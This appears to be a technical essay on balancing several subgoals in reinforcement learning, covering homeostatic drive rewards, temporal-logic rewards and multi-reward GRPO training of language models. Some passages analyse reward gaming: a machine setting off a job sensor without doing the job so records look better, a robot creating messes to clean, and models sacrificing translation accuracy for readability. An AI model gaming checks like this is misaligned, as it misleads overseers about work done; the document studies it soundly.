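Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, which makes large deficits count for more. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 4 units short of food and 1 unit short of water has a drive of √(4⁴ + 1⁴), or about 16.03. One unit of food reduces the drive by 6.98, while one unit of water reduces it by 0.03. If the animal were 1 unit short of food and not thirsty, the same unit of food would reduce the drive by 1. The reward for meeting a need therefore grows with the deficit, as a plain sum of rewards requires if the system is to attend to every goal.

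The example also shows a large need suppressing the reward for a small one. Keramati and Gutkin treat this as support for the theory, because hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals and a lack of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus. In a machine, the same effect could lead to neglected needs. If one need were large and impossible to meet, the machine would earn almost nothing for serving the others, and any ordinary reward for another task could outweigh that. A drive with m = 1 avoids this, because each need then contributes separately.

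The theory also covers needs that have not yet arisen. In one experiment, animals received a cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature shrank until it disappeared. When the cue came without the injection on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent that could start a warming response on seeing the cue learned to do so, because this reduced the later deviation from normal temperature. A system that learns from drive reduction can therefore act before a need becomes urgent, which ageing cannot do.

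Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with a discount factor γ below 1, maximising these rewards is the same as minimising the discounted sum of deviations from the setpoint. In discrete steps, rearranging the terms shows why:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the total reward is highest when the later drives are lowest. Without discounting, the rewards over any period add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that nearly starved before eating would earn as much as one that ate regularly, if both started and finished in the same condition. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason animals discount the future.

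The factor 1 − γ causes a problem when the machine also earns ordinary rewards. A drive of 100 reduces its reward by 40 points per step when γ is 0.6 but by only 1 point when γ is 0.99, so a machine with a high γ could leave a large drive unsatisfied while it collected rewards for job 1. Penalizing the drive itself at every step, as the growing waiting penalty does, would avoid this problem.

Later research has mostly tested or extended the theory as an account of animals. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to salt appetite and to dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds an explanation of how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's condition, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement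 learning* combines the theory with deep neural networks. These studies bear on whether animals work this way, which doesn't settle whether such rewards would stop a machine from neglecting a job.

### Walking between food and water

Even when the state includes the right needs, a poor rule for choosing between them can leave all of them unmet. Minsky gives the example of an animal with food to the north and water to the south. Suppose the two places are ten steps apart, hunger and thirst each rise by 1 at every step, and each step spent eating or drinking removes 5 units of the matching need. The animal always acts on its stronger need and stays where it is if the two are equal.

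It starts at the food with both needs at 20. After one step of eating, its hunger is 16 and its thirst is 21, so it leaves for the water. It arrives with hunger at 26 and thirst at 31, drinks for two steps, and turns back with hunger at 28 and thirst at 23. From then on, it spends two steps at each place and ten steps walking each way. Over each 24-step round trip, each need rises by 24 and falls by only 10, so both grow forever.

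The animal serves each need at least once every 24 steps, so it meets a limit on the time between servings, but it still slowly dies. If it stayed eight steps at each place, a round trip would take 36 steps and could remove 40 units of each need, which is more than the need grows in that time.

One remedy is to give each goal a minimum period in control. Humphrys prefers to include in the state whether food and water are in sight. He follows Sahota, who blamed the problem on choosing by urgency without regard to the situation. W-learning uses this information to keep the animal eating, although the animal might leave the food earlier if water were also in sight.

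A system that maximises the total accounts for the points it loses by switching, but it may do so by letting jobs wait much longer. If job 3 were ten steps away from job 1 and the machine earned nothing on the way, it would lose 104 points on each visit instead of 4. With c = 0.02, the best gap between visits would rise from 20 steps to about 102. A designer who wanted a shorter gap would need a higher penalty, and the machine would then spend more of its time travelling.

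### Needs that a system misjudges or creates

The drive falls when the body absorbs food, but Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal calculates its reward earlier, from taste and smell. This would explain why animals seek out saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories. Keramati and Gutkin also describe an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water delivered to the mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. Maximising reward keeps the body stable only if the senses give an unbiased estimate of how the food or water will affect it.

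A waiting counter has the same weakness, because it resets when a sensor registers that the machine has done job 3. Suppose the machine could set off the sensor without doing the work, and would lose 1 point instead of 4. With c = 0.02, it would set off the sensor every ten steps and never do job 3. In the designer's records, job 3 would appear to get twice as many turns as before.

A system may also gain reward by creating a need. If the House Robot had been able to drop dirt, it could have earned points by picking it up again. Drive reduction removes this incentive, because the system loses as many points by making the mess as it gains by cleaning it up. With discounting, the system loses slightly overall, because the loss comes before the gain.

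A bonus for long waits, used instead of a penalty, can give the machine a reason to delay. Suppose job 3 earns its usual 1 point plus 0.1 points for each step since its last turn. If the machine does it every g steps, the long-run average is 5.1 − 4/g. The bonus builds up at the same rate however often the machine collects it, so a longer gap always gives a higher average. A discount factor of 0.6 gives the machine a reason to collect the bonus sooner, and it does job 3 about every 42 steps. Another solution is to let the bonus grow more slowly as the wait gets longer. If it is twice the square root of the wait, the best gap under the long-run average is 16 steps.

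### Language models with two needs

Few benchmarks in AI safety test whether a system can balance needs over a long run. Pihlakas (2024) designed several on simulated grids in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*. In one, the agent needs both food and drink, and it loses points for too little or too much of either. Another adds gold and silver, which the agent can collect without limit but has to keep in balance. Pihlakas argues that the penalty on a safety goal should grow exponentially with the deviation from its target, so that unlimited rewards from other goals cannot outweigh it.

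In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) turned the idea into text-only tests for large language models. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten trials of 100 steps on each test. At each step, the model received the current levels and its latest reward, then chose how much to consume.

Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often began well and then consumed far too much of one. In one trial, GPT-4o mini started increasing its consumption of the second quantity at step 31, by 5 units at a time with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units per step, and that quantity was 10,984 units above its target. In the excerpts from that trial, the first quantity stayed within about ten units of its target, so the model failed more by overconsuming the second quantity than by neglecting the first. Pihlakas,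 Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that in other trials a model stopped correcting one of the quantities when it drifted.

Neglect was clearer in a test where the model divided 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the first goal from step 11 to the end. The goals ended with totals of 1,076 and 154, although an even split would have earned more reward. A hint that the goals needed balancing improved performance considerably, but in one trial GPT-4o mini had the hint and still gave all 10 units to the second goal from step 6.

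These results do not show that rewards based on need fail when a system maximises them, because the models read the rewards as text during the test without being trained on them. The paper also gives selected excerpts instead of total scores, so it does not establish how common each failure was. Both models are several generations old, so the results are a weak guide to current models.

Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions, which would fit failures that began after a period of success and then persisted. They also suspect that developers combined training rewards as a linear sum, which would have taught the models that a gain on one goal can make up for neglecting another. They did not test either explanation.

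## Requiring that every subgoal be served again and again

A penalty on waiting protects a subgoal only if the penalty is large enough compared with the other rewards. A designer can avoid that comparison by writing the requirement as a condition that each run of the system either meets or breaks, then looking for the policy most likely to meet it. Linear temporal logic is the usual language for such conditions.

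### One formula and a record of the round

Only two operators of the logic matter here. G means "at every step from now on", and F means "at this step or some later one". GF served₃ therefore means that a step on job 3 always still lies ahead, so the machine does job 3 infinitely often. The requirement for the three-job machine is

GF served₁ ∧ GF served₂ ∧ GF served₃,

where ∧ means "and".

Researchers turn a formula into a reward by first converting it into an automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time. The automaton for this formula has one set of steps for each job, and it accepts a run if steps from every set occur infinitely often. Computer scientists call this rule a generalised Büchi condition.

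This automaton needs only one state, so it keeps no record of which jobs the machine has done lately. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, add one. On the three-job machine, their method works like this:

1. Start a round with no job marked.
2. When the machine does an unmarked job, mark it and pay a fixed reward r.
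3. Pay nothing for a job that already has a mark.
4. When every job has a mark, erase the marks and start the next round.

The record has seven possible states, because the marks disappear as soon as all three are present. Any ordinary learning algorithm can maximise this reward once the record is added to the state. A machine that drops job 3 never finishes its current round, so it earns r at most twice more and then nothing. Oura and colleagues prove that maximising this reward finds a policy that meets the condition, if one exists, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1. But their guarantee is weak, because they count a policy as meeting the condition if it does so with any probability above zero.

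An older approach makes the system serve the subgoals in a fixed order. It needs only ten record states for ten subgoals, while the marks need 1,023. But a household robot that picked up some dirt on its way to a fire would get no credit for it unless dirt was next in the order.

Oura and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated robot in a building with eight rooms and a corridor. The robot had to keep entering two of the rooms from the corridor, in any order, and never enter four of the others. Each move went as intended with probability 0.9. There were 100 training sessions of 1,000 episodes each, with a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.95. Both approaches learned a policy that met the requirement, but the one with the marks learned faster.

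An earlier method failed because it left the record out of the state. The robot was in the same state whenever it stood in the corridor, so a policy with one fixed action per state always sent it to the same room. Choosing between the two rooms at random would also have solved the problem, as it does for a three-job machine without a counter.

The "and" in the formula matters because the weighted sum of success probabilities that Hammond and colleagues use can still favour a policy that neglects a subgoal. Suppose policy A has a 0.6 probability of serving both subgoals for ever and otherwise serves neither, while policy B always serves subgoal 1 and never serves subgoal 2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.7, so the sum favours B. A single formula that requires both subgoals favours A, which satisfies it with probability 0.6, while B satisfies it with probability 0.

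A weakness of the single formula is that if job 3 broke down for good, every policy would score 0, so the machine would gain nothing by continuing with jobs 1 and 2.

### What "infinitely often" leaves open

A schedule that leaves job 1 only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on meets the requirement and still averages 5 points per step in the long run.

Putting the requirement ahead of the reward still allows the sparse schedule. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) look for the highest long-run average among the policies most likely to meet a condition. The sparse schedule averages 5, the most that any policy for the three-job machine can average, so it is among the best. A machine with finite memory cannot follow it, because it cannot count ever longer gaps. It can do jobs 2 and 3 once every thousand steps,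 or once every million, but each longer gap raises the average a little, so there is no best policy with finite memory.

With a discount factor γ, doing job 3 at step t, counting from 0, loses 4γᵗ points. At Humphrys's γ of 0.6, this is 0.024 points at step 10 and about 3 × 10⁻²² at step 100. If every job must be done again and again, no policy is best, because the machine can always gain by waiting a little longer before doing job 3. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) gives an example in which choosing letter a earns a reward of 1 and choosing letter b earns nothing, but b must occur infinitely often. The paper therefore looks for policies that come close to the best possible reward.

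On the three-job machine, doing only job 1 would earn a discounted total of 12.5. The closer a policy comes to this total, the longer it must wait before doing job 3. A policy that comes within 0.001 cannot do job 3 before step 17.

### A bonus for each completed round

The designer could keep the ordinary rewards and add a bonus B for each round in which the machine does all three jobs. The cheapest round of T steps has one step on job 2, one on job 3 and T − 2 on job 1. It earns 5(T − 2) + 3 + 1 + B, so the average per step is

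5 + (B − 6)/T.

| Bonus | Rounds of 3 steps | Rounds of 10 steps | Rounds of 100 steps | No round completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.67 | 4.90 | 4.99 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 5.33 | 5.10 | 5.01 | 5 |

If B is below 6, longer rounds are always better, and the machine does best by never completing one. If B is above 6, the machine does best with the shortest possible round, which takes three steps and gives each job a third of its time. No bonus makes ten-step rounds better than both three-step rounds and no rounds at all. The bonus therefore has a threshold, as a weight in a weighted sum does, but above it the machine rotates through the jobs instead of doing only one.

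Splitting the bonus into a reward of r for each newly marked job gives the same result, with a threshold of r = 2. Discounting raises the threshold for a single bonus, because the machine gives up reward on job 2 before the bonus arrives. With a discount factor of 0.6, the bonus must exceed 7.33.

A bonus produces a ten-step rotation only if the designer adds a clock. For example, if the machine earns a bonus above 6 only for rounds of at least ten steps, rounds of exactly ten steps are the best choice. The gap for job 3 could still reach 19 steps, as it could with ten-step episodes.

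### Limits on the gap

A designer who cares about the gap can limit it in the formula. If the limit is ten steps, the formula requires that, at every step, the machine does job 3 now or at one of the next nine steps. Ordinary temporal logic can express this by listing the ten possibilities. The extra operator in Prompt-LTL is useful when a designer wants some limit to exist without choosing a number.

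The automaton for this condition has a countdown for each job. Doing the job restarts its countdown, and missing a deadline puts the automaton permanently in a failure state. With ten-step limits on jobs 2 and 3, the policy with the highest reward among those that never fail spends 80 per cent of its steps on job 1 and 10 per cent on each of the others. A high enough penalty on late jobs produces the same split, but with the automaton the designer does not have to choose a penalty. Even if the reward for job 1 rose from 5 to 50, the machine would still do job 3 once in every ten steps.

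The machine has to plan ahead. At the start, jobs 2 and 3 are both due by step 10, and it can do only one of them at that step, so it must do the other by step 9.

Gap limits can also conflict even when the minimum shares of time they imply add up to less than the time available. Suppose job 1 must come up at least once in every two steps, job 2 in every three and job 3 in every hundred. The minimum shares add up to only about 84 per cent of the machine's time, but no schedule can meet the limits. Whenever the machine does job 3, the steps just before and after it must both go to job 1, which leaves three steps in a row without job 2. The machine can avoid this only by doing job 3 at the first step, and then it can never do job 3 again.

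The gap limit has a more serious problem when actions can fail by chance. In the robot experiment, each attempt to leave the corridor fails with probability 0.1, so a run of failures long enough to break any given limit will eventually occur with probability 1. Every policy therefore has probability 0 of keeping the limit forever, and the condition does not distinguish a careful robot from one that never tries. Requiring the robot to enter both rooms infinitely often avoids this problem, because no finite delay violates that requirement.

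One solution is to apply the gap limit for a fixed period. Suppose each attempt at a job fails with probability 0.1 and the robot can make three attempts before each deadline. It misses a deadline with probability 0.001, so it meets 1,000 deadlines in a row with probability 0.37. For a robot that leaves time for only two attempts, that probability is 0.00004. The condition now favours the more careful robot, but over 10,000 deadlines even that robot's chance falls to about 0.00005. The designer could instead subtract points for each missed deadline, but would again have to choose the size of the penalty.

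### Faults in turning formulas into rewards

Early methods for translating logic into rewards could favour the wrong policy. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed rewarding steps that should occur infinitely often and penalising steps that should eventually stop. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) identified two faults in this scheme.

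One fault is that the reward depends on how often the required steps occur, although the condition requires only that they keep occurring. Suppose one policy is certain to complete a required step every ten steps, while another has a 0.5 probability of always completing one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never completing any. With a reward of 1 for each required step, the expected average rewards per step are 0.1 and 0.5, so the second policy scores higher. Yet the first policy is certain to meet the condition, while the second meets it only with probability 0.5.

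The scheme can also fail when there are two ways to succeed, because it rewards only one of them. In a small grid world, a robot has to reach one of two safe cells and stay there. Its first move takes it to one of them at random, so it can always succeed by staying there. If the reward covers only one cell and each is equally likely, the robot leaves the other cell to look for the rewarded one. It then succeeds with probability at most 2/3.

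Hahn and colleagues correct both faults by using a different automaton and giving a reward only for reaching a final state. On the three-job machine, each completed round would send the machine to the final state with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number just below 1. A machine that keeps completing rounds reaches that state with probability 1, however rare the rounds are. With ζ = 0.99, a machine that completes ten rounds and then stops has only about a 0.1 probability of reaching it. The scheme therefore makes the machine serve every job infinitely often, but doesn't reward it for shortening the gaps between rounds.

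ζ has to be close enough to 1 for policies to be ranked correctly. Hahn and colleagues show that (1 − ζ)f < δ is enough. Here f is the largest expected number of misleading successes before a policy settles into its long-run behaviour, and δ is the difference in success probability between the best policy and the best of the others. If f is 40 and δ is 0.01, any ζ above 0.99975 is close enough.

An experiment tested how ζ affected a choice between two chains of states. The first chain had apparent successes at every step but led to a dead end, while the second had none until its end, where successes continued forever. The program trained for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ. With ζ near 0, it rated the chains equally and chose between them at random, so it met the condition half the time. At higher values it chose the second chain, but it correctly estimated the first chain's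 chance of success as 0 only when ζ was 0.9999.

A high ζ also delays the reward. At 0.9999, the machine completes an average of 10,000 rounds before it reaches the final state. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) addresses this delay with a reward that arrives sooner and is equivalent to what the paper calls a biased discount. On the three-job machine, the designer could give a reward of 1 − ζ for each completed round and apply a discount of ζ only when a round ends. A policy that completes k rounds then receives a total reward of 1 − ζᵏ, which is also its probability of reaching the final state.

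*Mungojerrie* (2021) describes a software tool with several built-in reward schemes, one of which may produce suboptimal policies. According to the paper, the others guarantee that maximising the reward also maximises the probability of meeting the condition.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no long-run average reward can correctly express "serve every subgoal infinitely often" in every environment, if the reward has finite memory and depends only on which subgoals were served. Such a reward has to be higher by some margin for constant service than for no service. Very rare service earns almost the same as none, so a system can earn more by gambling on a high chance of constant service than by choosing rare service that is certain to continue forever.

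They also prove that no discounted reward, even with unlimited memory, can express "at least once" in every environment. A route that is certain to reach its goal but takes very long has almost the same discounted reward as one that never arrives, so a quick route with a small risk of failure can have a higher one. The guarantees for discount factors or values of ζ close enough to 1 are consistent with this result because how close they must be depends on the environment. A designer who does not know the environment's probabilities cannot calculate the threshold.

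Alur and colleagues left open whether long-run average rewards would work if they could also depend on the environment's states and the system's actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that they do, provided the reward has finite memory. The reward is 1 per step once the system settles into a fixed pattern of behaviour that meets the condition, so frequent service earns no more than rare service. The paper shows why memory is necessary with the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward has no memory, a car that never visits has the same long-run average as one that visits once.

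### What a program can learn

Even with a correct reward, a designer may not know when to stop training. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study guarantees that a program will, with high probability, find a nearly best policy after an amount of training fixed in advance. That amount may depend on the numbers of states and actions and the required accuracy, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. They prove that such a guarantee exists only for conditions that can always be settled within a fixed number of steps.

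A robot that has two buttons and must eventually reach its charger illustrates their argument. Each press of one button takes it to the charger with probability p, each press of the other takes it to a locked room with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. Always pressing the charger button is the best policy and is certain to succeed eventually, but the robot has to find out which button that is. If p is 0.0001, it has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing either button work in 1,000 presses, and if neither does, it has to guess. Any number of presses the designer allows will be too few if p is small enough.

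The same criterion applies to the different meanings of "attended to".

| Requirement for job 3 | When a finite part of a run settles it | Guarantee after a fixed amount of training |
|---|---|---|
| At least once | only if the machine meets it | no |
| Infinitely often | never | no |
| Gap of at most ten steps for ever | only if the machine breaks it | no |
| Gap of at most ten steps for the first 1,000 steps | always, by step 1,000 | yes |

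These limits matter less when the designer knows something about the environment. If the designer knew that p was at least 0.01, 500 presses would reveal the right button with a probability above 99 per cent. The three-job machine has no unknown probabilities, so the problem does not arise there. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that an algorithm can still learn such conditions, approaching the best policy as training continues without end, but nobody can fix in advance how long it will take to get close.

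Many of these methods also train in episodes and return the system to its starting state after each one. A robot learning in a family's home has no such resets. Kazemi and colleagues avoid resets by maximising the long-run average reward over one continuous run. Their program keeps a running estimate of the average reward and adjusts its action values according to how far each reward is above or below that estimate.

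The method requires that the system can always return to any state, except for some early states that it may leave for good. An automaton for a permanent gap limit breaks this requirement because it can never leave its failure state after a missed deadline. Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict the method to conditions that stay true whatever finite stretch of behaviour is added at the start. They report that the method reliably learned the best policies in tests without resets, including cases where earlier methods failed.

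This restriction allows "infinitely often" but rules out a permanent gap limit. A designer could instead require that, from some point on, every gap be at most ten steps. This requirement is allowed and tolerates mistakes during training, but a robot whose moves sometimes fail at random would still have no chance of meeting it.

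## Training language models on several rewards

Developers of language models now use weighted sums of rewards on a far larger scale than earlier research did with grids and simulated robots. After a model has learned to predict text, they usually train it further with reinforcement learning. They want each answer to be correct, follow a required format, stay within a length limit and avoid harm. Some developers also score answers against a checklist of the user's instructions. Here a subgoal is one requirement on an answer, and a model drops a subgoal when it regularly fails to meet that requirement.

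### Where the sum enters

A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe how developers usually apply it to several rewards:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. The program scores each answer on every reward and adds up the scores, often with weights.
3. It subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total and divides the result by the standard deviation of the totals. The result is the answer's advantage.
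4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

The weighted sum enters at step 2. After that, the program works only with the totals.

A model can neglect a requirement because of an objective failure or a learning failure. In an objective failure, the model that earns the highest total neglects the requirement, as the three-job machine neglects job 3. In a learning failure, the model with the highest total would meet the requirement, but training doesn't find that model, often because the reward for the requirement is small, rare or hard to earn. A rough check is to compare the total of the neglectful model with that of a model that better meets the requirement. If the neglectful model has the lower total, training failed to find a higher-scoring model, which points to a learning failure. A higher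 total points to an objective failure.

Humphrys thought his single learner scored low in the House Robot because large or frequent rewards drowned out small or rare ones, which is a failure of learning. He expected such a program to serve only one or two main parts of the total reward, though he did not measure this. A language model could have the same problem, because one network produces every answer and a change made for one prompt also affects the answers to others.

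### What the totals hide

Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being correct and 1 point for having the right format, and the model writes two answers to each prompt. The table compares advantages calculated from the totals with advantages calculated for each reward separately and then added.

| First answer meets | Second answer meets | Totals | Advantages from totals | Advantages from separate rewards |
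|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | correctness only | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| neither | format only | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| neither | both | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| correctness only | format only | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When advantages are computed from total rewards, an answer that meets both requirements gets no larger an advantage than one that only has the right format. Weighting the rewards often makes no difference. If correctness counted double, the advantages would stay the same whenever the first answer met neither requirement, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. In a group whose answers differed only in format, even a weight of a thousandth on format would produce the same advantages as a weight of one.

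Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately, adds the results and then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts. This distinguishes responses that meet both requirements from those that meet only one. Distinguishing responses that are only correct from those that only follow the format also requires unequal weights, which GDPO applies after the separate normalisation because that step would otherwise cancel them.

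One example in Liu and colleagues' paper is wrong. Three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. They claim that their method gives non-zero advantages here, but the normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on one reward and the negatives of these on the other, so with equal weights they cancel.

The spread of each reward matters too. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a very large group, if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. A reward can therefore dominate training just because it varies more. The paper's method also normalises each reward separately, which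 makes both correlations about 0.71.

Normalising each reward separately can give a trivial difference or a little noise as much influence as a real improvement. For example, two answers with readability scores of 0.700 and 0.701 get the same readability advantages as two answers that score 0 and 1.

### Rewards that training failed to learn

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on a choice between 50 options, each with a hidden average value. Each of three rewards depended on that value and on random noise, with a standard deviation of 10, 1 or 0.1. The same option was best on average for all three, so the goals did not conflict and any positive weights would favour it. GRPO still improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, which was a failure of learning. Normalising each reward separately improved all three.

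In a more practical case, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct. The other gave 1 point for using the required format. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
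| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26 | 0 |
| Separate normalisation | 32.81 | 80.66 |

The version without division did not meet the format requirement at all. Its correctness reward during training was about as high as with separate normalisation, so a model that also learned the format would have had a higher total. The sum therefore did not cause this failure. Leaving out the division also preserves differences between totals, which suggests that lost information is not the whole explanation.

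### Requirements that the sum trades away

One example in Ichihara and colleagues' paper looks similar but has a different cause. They trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned to avoid difficult Japanese words. In this example, it answered with a simplified English sentence instead of a Japanese one, and scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy.

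On the test set, the GRPO model averaged 0.60 for accuracy and 0.90 for readability, a total of 1.50. The model trained with separate normalisation averaged 0.66 and 0.69, a total of 1.35. The plain sum is therefore higher for the worse translator. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the GRPO model to the untrained one only 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.8 per cent for the separately normalised model. Separate normalisation helped here by changing the effective weights, not by raising the total.

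In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, training on the sum also improved results on one requirement while worsening them on another. They gave 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, training DeepSeek-R1-7B with GRPO cut the share of overlong answers from 85.6 to 2.1 per cent, but accuracy fell from 55.4 to 50.2 per cent.

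Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, with or without separate normalisation. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model concentrates on the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to make up for the difference in difficulty. Arithmetic explains at least part of this, because training gained 83.5 points on length and lost 5.2 on accuracy. On these figures, the trade raises the weighted total for any length weight above about 0.06. The lowest weight they tried, 0.25, did make overlong AIME answers clearly more common.

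The smaller DeepSeek-R1-1.5B also had a learning failure, since GRPO did not find a model that was better on both requirements. With separate normalisation, the model was more accurate on AIME than with GRPO (29.4 against 23.1 per cent), and fewer of its responses were too long (6.5 against 10.8 per cent).

### The search agent

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar trade in a language model with four billion parameters that answers questions by searching a text collection. Its reward had five parts:

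- points for overlap between the words of its answer and those of the reference answer, a measure called F1;
- points for grounding, meaning that the retrieved passages supported the answer;
- penalties for the number of searches, for repeated searches and for malformed tool calls.

Each part of the reward counted whether or not the answer was right. At training step 500, the agent's average exact-match accuracy was about 26.8 per cent. By step 1,000, grounding had risen to about 88 per cent and the agent made only about one search per question, but accuracy had fallen to about 19.9 per cent. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum answer length, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

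Verma blames the problem on rewarding each goal separately and argues that new weights would only move it. This is less clear than Verma suggests, because an agent that was accurate, well grounded and economical would earn the highest total under any positive weights. The sum can favour inaccurate answers only if this model could not meet all three goals at once, or if training led it towards the easier rewards first.

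The evidence is also weaker than it looks. The book is one person's account of his own runs, and the table reporting the fall in accuracy omits the number of questions. Some of Verma's other evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, with a margin of error he estimates at roughly 16 percentage points. Two later evaluations of the same improved agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, an unexplained difference larger than the fall from 26.8 to 19.9.

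### Paying secondary rewards only after the main one

One remedy is a gate, which gives a secondary reward only if the answer meets the main requirement. Liu and colleagues tested a version on DeepSeek-R1-7B in which an answer gets the length point only if it is also correct. A short wrong answer then gets nothing, whereas the plain sum would give it as much as a long correct one.

| Training | Accuracy on MATH (%) | Too long on MATH (%) | Accuracy on AIME (%) | Too long on AIME (%) |
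|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 26.0 | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO | 94.1 | 0.5 | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GRPO with gate | 93.2 | 2.7 | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| Separate normalisation | 93.9 | 0.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Separate normalisation with gate | 93.9 | 1.4 | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The gate recovered accuracy on the hard AIME problems but led to more overlong answers. It made little difference to accuracy on the easier MATH problems. This pattern makes sense because, with the gate, the model gets no reward for brevity on problems it never solves. Changing the length weight also had a steadier effect with the gate in place.

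Verma used a smooth gate, with the reward

F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding points − penalties),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma reports that the gate stopped the agent from gaining reward by getting worse. In a later test, an agent without the gate kept training but did worse, while one trained on F1 alone collapsed at about step 600 and made needless searches. The extra rewards evidently helped keep training going, even in a plain sum.

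This gate also switches off the penalties. An agent that gets a question completely wrong isn't penalized for twenty repeated searches, so it has no incentive to limit its searches on questions it can't answer. If almost every answer is wrong, the gate stays nearly closed and the other rewards have almost no effect on training. Verma recommends first training on examples, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

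A gate, which grants one reward only if another requirement is met, protects only the requirement that controls it. If correctness controlled the reward for safety, a wrong answer would lose no further reward for being unsafe. *V-Rubrics* (2026) does the reverse for answers about images. It lists errors to avoid, and a confirmed violation cancels the credit for everything else.

### All-or-nothing rewards and partial credit

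With a checklist, a developer can reward a model for each item an answer meets, or only when the answer meets every item. Partial credit has the same weakness as any sum, because meeting some items can offset missing another. Suppose one model always meets four of five items and omits the hardest, while a second meets all five in 70 per cent of its answers and none in the rest. If each item carries equal credit, the first model averages 0.8 per answer and the second 0.7. The all-or-nothing reward gives the first model 0 and the second an average of 0.7.

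When each item is either met or not met, the all-or-nothing reward equals the lowest item score. Using this reward therefore means applying the maximin rule, which maximises the lowest subgoal score, to individual answers.

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about which reward trains models better. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick, and *ScopeIF* (2026) trained two smaller Qwen3 models. The table shows the percentage of test answers that met every requirement.

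| Model and test | Before training | All-or-nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick on AdvancedIF | 51.4 | 58.1 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-4B on ScopeIF's test | 5.2 | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B on ScopeIF's test | 7.2 | 14.2 | 17.7 |

The most likely explanation is that the untrained models succeeded at different rates. If each answer has a 5.2 per cent chance of meeting every requirement, about 65 per cent of groups of eight answers contain no success. All eight answers then earn 0, their advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. At a success rate of 51.4 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent of groups would give no signal. Real prompts vary in difficulty, which makes uninformative groups more common than these estimates. *ScopeIF* also found that two answers in a group most often had the same reward when rewards were all-or-nothing. But the two studies used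 different models, prompts and judges, so this explanation is still a guess.

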